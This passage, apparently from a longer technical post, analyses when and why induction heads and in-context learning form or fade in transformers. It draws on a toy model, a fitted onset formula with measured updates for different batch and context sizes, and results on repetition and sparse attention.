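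However, removing the information from the single-symbol counts also changes how much the better solution lowers the loss. The paper doesn't give the size of this change, but for two symbols it follows from the definition of the chains. In the original setting, each symbol has its own probability of switching to the other, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With a long context, counting single symbols gives an average loss of about 0.56 nats, and counting what followed the current symbol gives 0.48, a difference of 0.08 nats. If both symbols instead share one random switching probability, they occur equally often, so their counts don't help with prediction. The two losses are then 0.69 and 0.50, a difference of 0.19 nats.

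In the toy model, this larger gain alone would more than halve the delay, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from removing the simpler solution. The paper says only that the simpler solution may delay the better one.

The two papers' results are compatible. Guessing among the labels in the context trains the output step that Reddy's circuit later uses, while counting symbols pulls the first layer toward the wrong position. A partial solution probably helps only when the later circuit can reuse what it trained. Crude copying in language models could both help and hinder induction, since it trains heads to copy tokens but leaves less loss for induction to remove.

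Training can also get stuck at a simple solution if that solution is a local minimum, where every small change to the weights raises the loss. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) shows that one-layer transformers can have bad local minima as well as the best possible solutions, depending on the data and the architecture. The training sequences come from a single Markov chain, so a model can learn their fixed statistics without looking anything up in the context. A model can therefore get stuck even when one layer is enough to reach a lower loss.

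### Which part forms first

The toy model is symmetric in the two heads, so G doesn't determine which one forms first. The order differs between experiments. In the language models of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads form before induction heads. On Markov chains, the simplified model in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* learns its second layer first, and the transformers seem to do the same, though the evidence for them is less clear.

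The most likely reason is that the parts reduce the loss by different amounts on their own. In natural text, a previous-token head is useful before any induction head exists. It isn't useful in this way on sequences whose transition probabilities change every time, so the first layer can do little to reduce the loss until the second layer has begun to match symbols. Explaining the order therefore requires knowing how much each part reduces the loss at each stage, not just how much the finished circuit does.

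### When induction heads form in language models

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the onset of induction heads to 35 language models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To locate the onset, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head during training, fitted a line with three straight segments and took the first bend. With B sequences in each batch and C tokens in each sequence,

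- updates before onset = e^13.26/(B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens before onset is e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

For six combinations of batch and context size, they also trained models with three random seeds each. The measured values are averages over the seeds:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates by the formula | Updates measured | Tokens measured |
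|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula captures the trend over a wide range but misses individual values by up to 37%. Larger batches and longer contexts make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens, so any claim that heads form "earlier" should specify updates or tokens. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which Aoyama and colleagues kept the same in all the models they trained themselves.

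Model size had no significant effect on the number of updates. Its fitted exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125, so a tenfold increase in parameters could reduce the number of updates by as much as 26% or raise it by as much as 33%. All the models above 350 million parameters used the same batch and context sizes, so the data can't show whether the effects of those two settings change in larger models.

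The payoff doesn't explain the effect of batch size. The average slope of the loss is the same for any batch size, so the toy model predicts the same number of updates. A larger batch only makes each estimate of the slope less noisy. In the measurements, going from 16 to 128 sequences cuts the number of updates by about 70%, but going from 128 to 512 cuts it by only 16%.

Longer contexts contain more repetition, so context size could act partly through the payoff. If only the number of tokens per update mattered, B and C would have the same exponent. The exponent for C is larger by 0.25, which amounts to a factor of two between contexts of 64 and 1,024 tokens. Over that range, the share of positions that are successful repeats (frequency times reliability) rises about fivefold in natural text. If the payoff rises at least as much, the onset responds to it far more weakly than the toy model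 predicts. The estimate is rough, because refitting the formula to the six combinations in the table reduces the difference to 0.12.

### Does more repetition bring the heads forward?

Aoyama and colleagues also selected training passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. A larger share made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply after onset (correlation 0.93, p = 0.002) and reach a higher value. It did not significantly change the onset (correlation −0.64, p = 0.12). When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

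This result could still be consistent with the toy model, where doubling G doubles the growth rate and halves the delay. The correlation is negative, so the heads tended to form earlier with more repetition, and the experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect on the onset. The p-values imply that the calculation used only seven models, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.75 to be significant.

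The results would also fit a delay that depends only partly on how much loss the circuit can remove. Suppose the model first needs 2,000 updates to learn other things, such as how to turn a copied token into a prediction, regardless of how much the text repeats. The circuit then takes another 500 updates to form if it can remove a lot of loss, or 1,000 if it can remove half as much. Halving the removable loss would halve the circuit's growth rate but move its onset only from 2,500 to 3,000 updates.

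The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes, can weaken the link further. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each step by the typical size of recent slopes. In the extreme case, every step has a fixed size and the slope determines only its direction, so the strengths in the toy model grow at the same speed whatever G is.

Repetition has a much stronger effect in a task that Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, designed for mathematical analysis. A model receives T tokens and must learn to attend to the relevant one and apply the right transformation to it. At first, it attends equally to all of them, so the relevant token makes up only 1/T of what it reads. Let w measure how far the model has learned the transformation, and s how much higher the relevant token's attention score is than the others'. Close to the start of training,

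- dw/dt = λ × (1 + s)
- ds/dt = λ × w
- λ = R/(T × √d)

where R is the number of times the relevant token appears and d is the number of dimensions in each token's vector. These equations closely resemble those of the toy model, except that w has a slope of its own and therefore grows first. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is about

- 1/(2λ) × ln(2ε/λ)

(The paper's main text omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.) With 512 tokens of 64 dimensions, the loss takes about 12,300 units of time to fall by 5% if the relevant token appears once, and 2,400 if it appears four times. The delay is about five times longer in the first case, even though the loss starts at the same value and can fall to zero in both.

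Two-layer transformers trained with Adam on a more realistic version of this task also learned sooner with more repetition. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made learning slower and more sensitive to the task's difficulty, as expected if Adam partly compensates for small slopes.

Zucchet and colleagues then tested a recall task that induction heads can solve, in which the model reads pairs of tokens and must complete one of them. Here the two attention layers developed their patterns at the same time. The delay grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power of 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it 4.8 times as long. Adding pairs also increases the loss that recall can remove. A model that guesses among the second tokens of the pairs has a loss of 2.77 nats with 16 different possibilities and 3.47 with 32, and recall can remove all of it.

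Repeating the relevant pair within a context made the ability emerge up to four times as fast. Making some queries more common across sequences made it emerge up to twice as fast. With too much repetition, the model performed poorly on tests without repetition, because it could learn shortcuts such as choosing the most frequent answer.

The two kinds of experiment vary repetition in different ways. Zucchet and colleagues put more copies of the relevant token in one context, which raises its share of the initially uniform attention. Aoyama and colleagues changed how many passages contained any repeated pair. Their results on context length also differ, since language models need fewer updates when contexts are longer, but learning in the recall task is delayed. Aoyama and colleagues explain that longer natural texts provide more tokens per update and more repeats, but also more wrong places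 to attend. They think the benefits outweigh the added difficulty in language modeling, while the recall task mainly measures that difficulty.

### In-context learning that fades

A circuit that has formed doesn't always last. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict either from examples in the context or from associations stored in their weights. Across a range of model sizes and datasets, in-context learning often appeared first and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling.

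In-context learning may reduce the loss by less as training continues, because the model gets better at predicting from its weights alone. Suppose the weights alone initially give the right answer a probability of 0.5, so that using the context perfectly lowers the loss by 0.69 nats. Once the weights alone give it 0.99, the context can lower the loss by only 0.01 nats. The loss reduction measured when a circuit forms is therefore not enough to determine whether the circuit will survive.

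*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a mathematical model in which two strategies compete but also help each other develop. In its experiments, in-context learning is faster to learn, but another strategy has an advantage late in training and replaces it. Making the example in the context match the query removes this advantage, and in-context learning then persists.

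In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's simulations. His networks were smaller than those of Singh and colleagues and didn't train on a fixed, finite dataset. Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorize their training data. When the context of some sequences lacked the answer, the network always ended up relying on its weights, because looking up the answer couldn't reduce the loss to zero. But when some items were common and many were rare, the network learned the common ones in its weights and used the context for the rest.

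Natural language has a similar mix of common and rare items, and new names keep appearing that no model can have memorized. This may be why the in-context learning score in Olsson and colleagues' models stays high to the end of training.

The amount of loss the finished circuit removes therefore doesn't explain the order in which its parts form, when they form, or why they persist. Explaining these would also require measuring slopes during training. At each checkpoint, experimenters could scale up one head's output by 1% and record the change in loss, then repeat the test with the other half of the circuit removed. In the toy model, the loss falls by 0.01 × G × a × b in the first test and doesn't change in the second. If the loss did fall in the second test, that would show that the head is useful without its partner, which could explain why it forms first.
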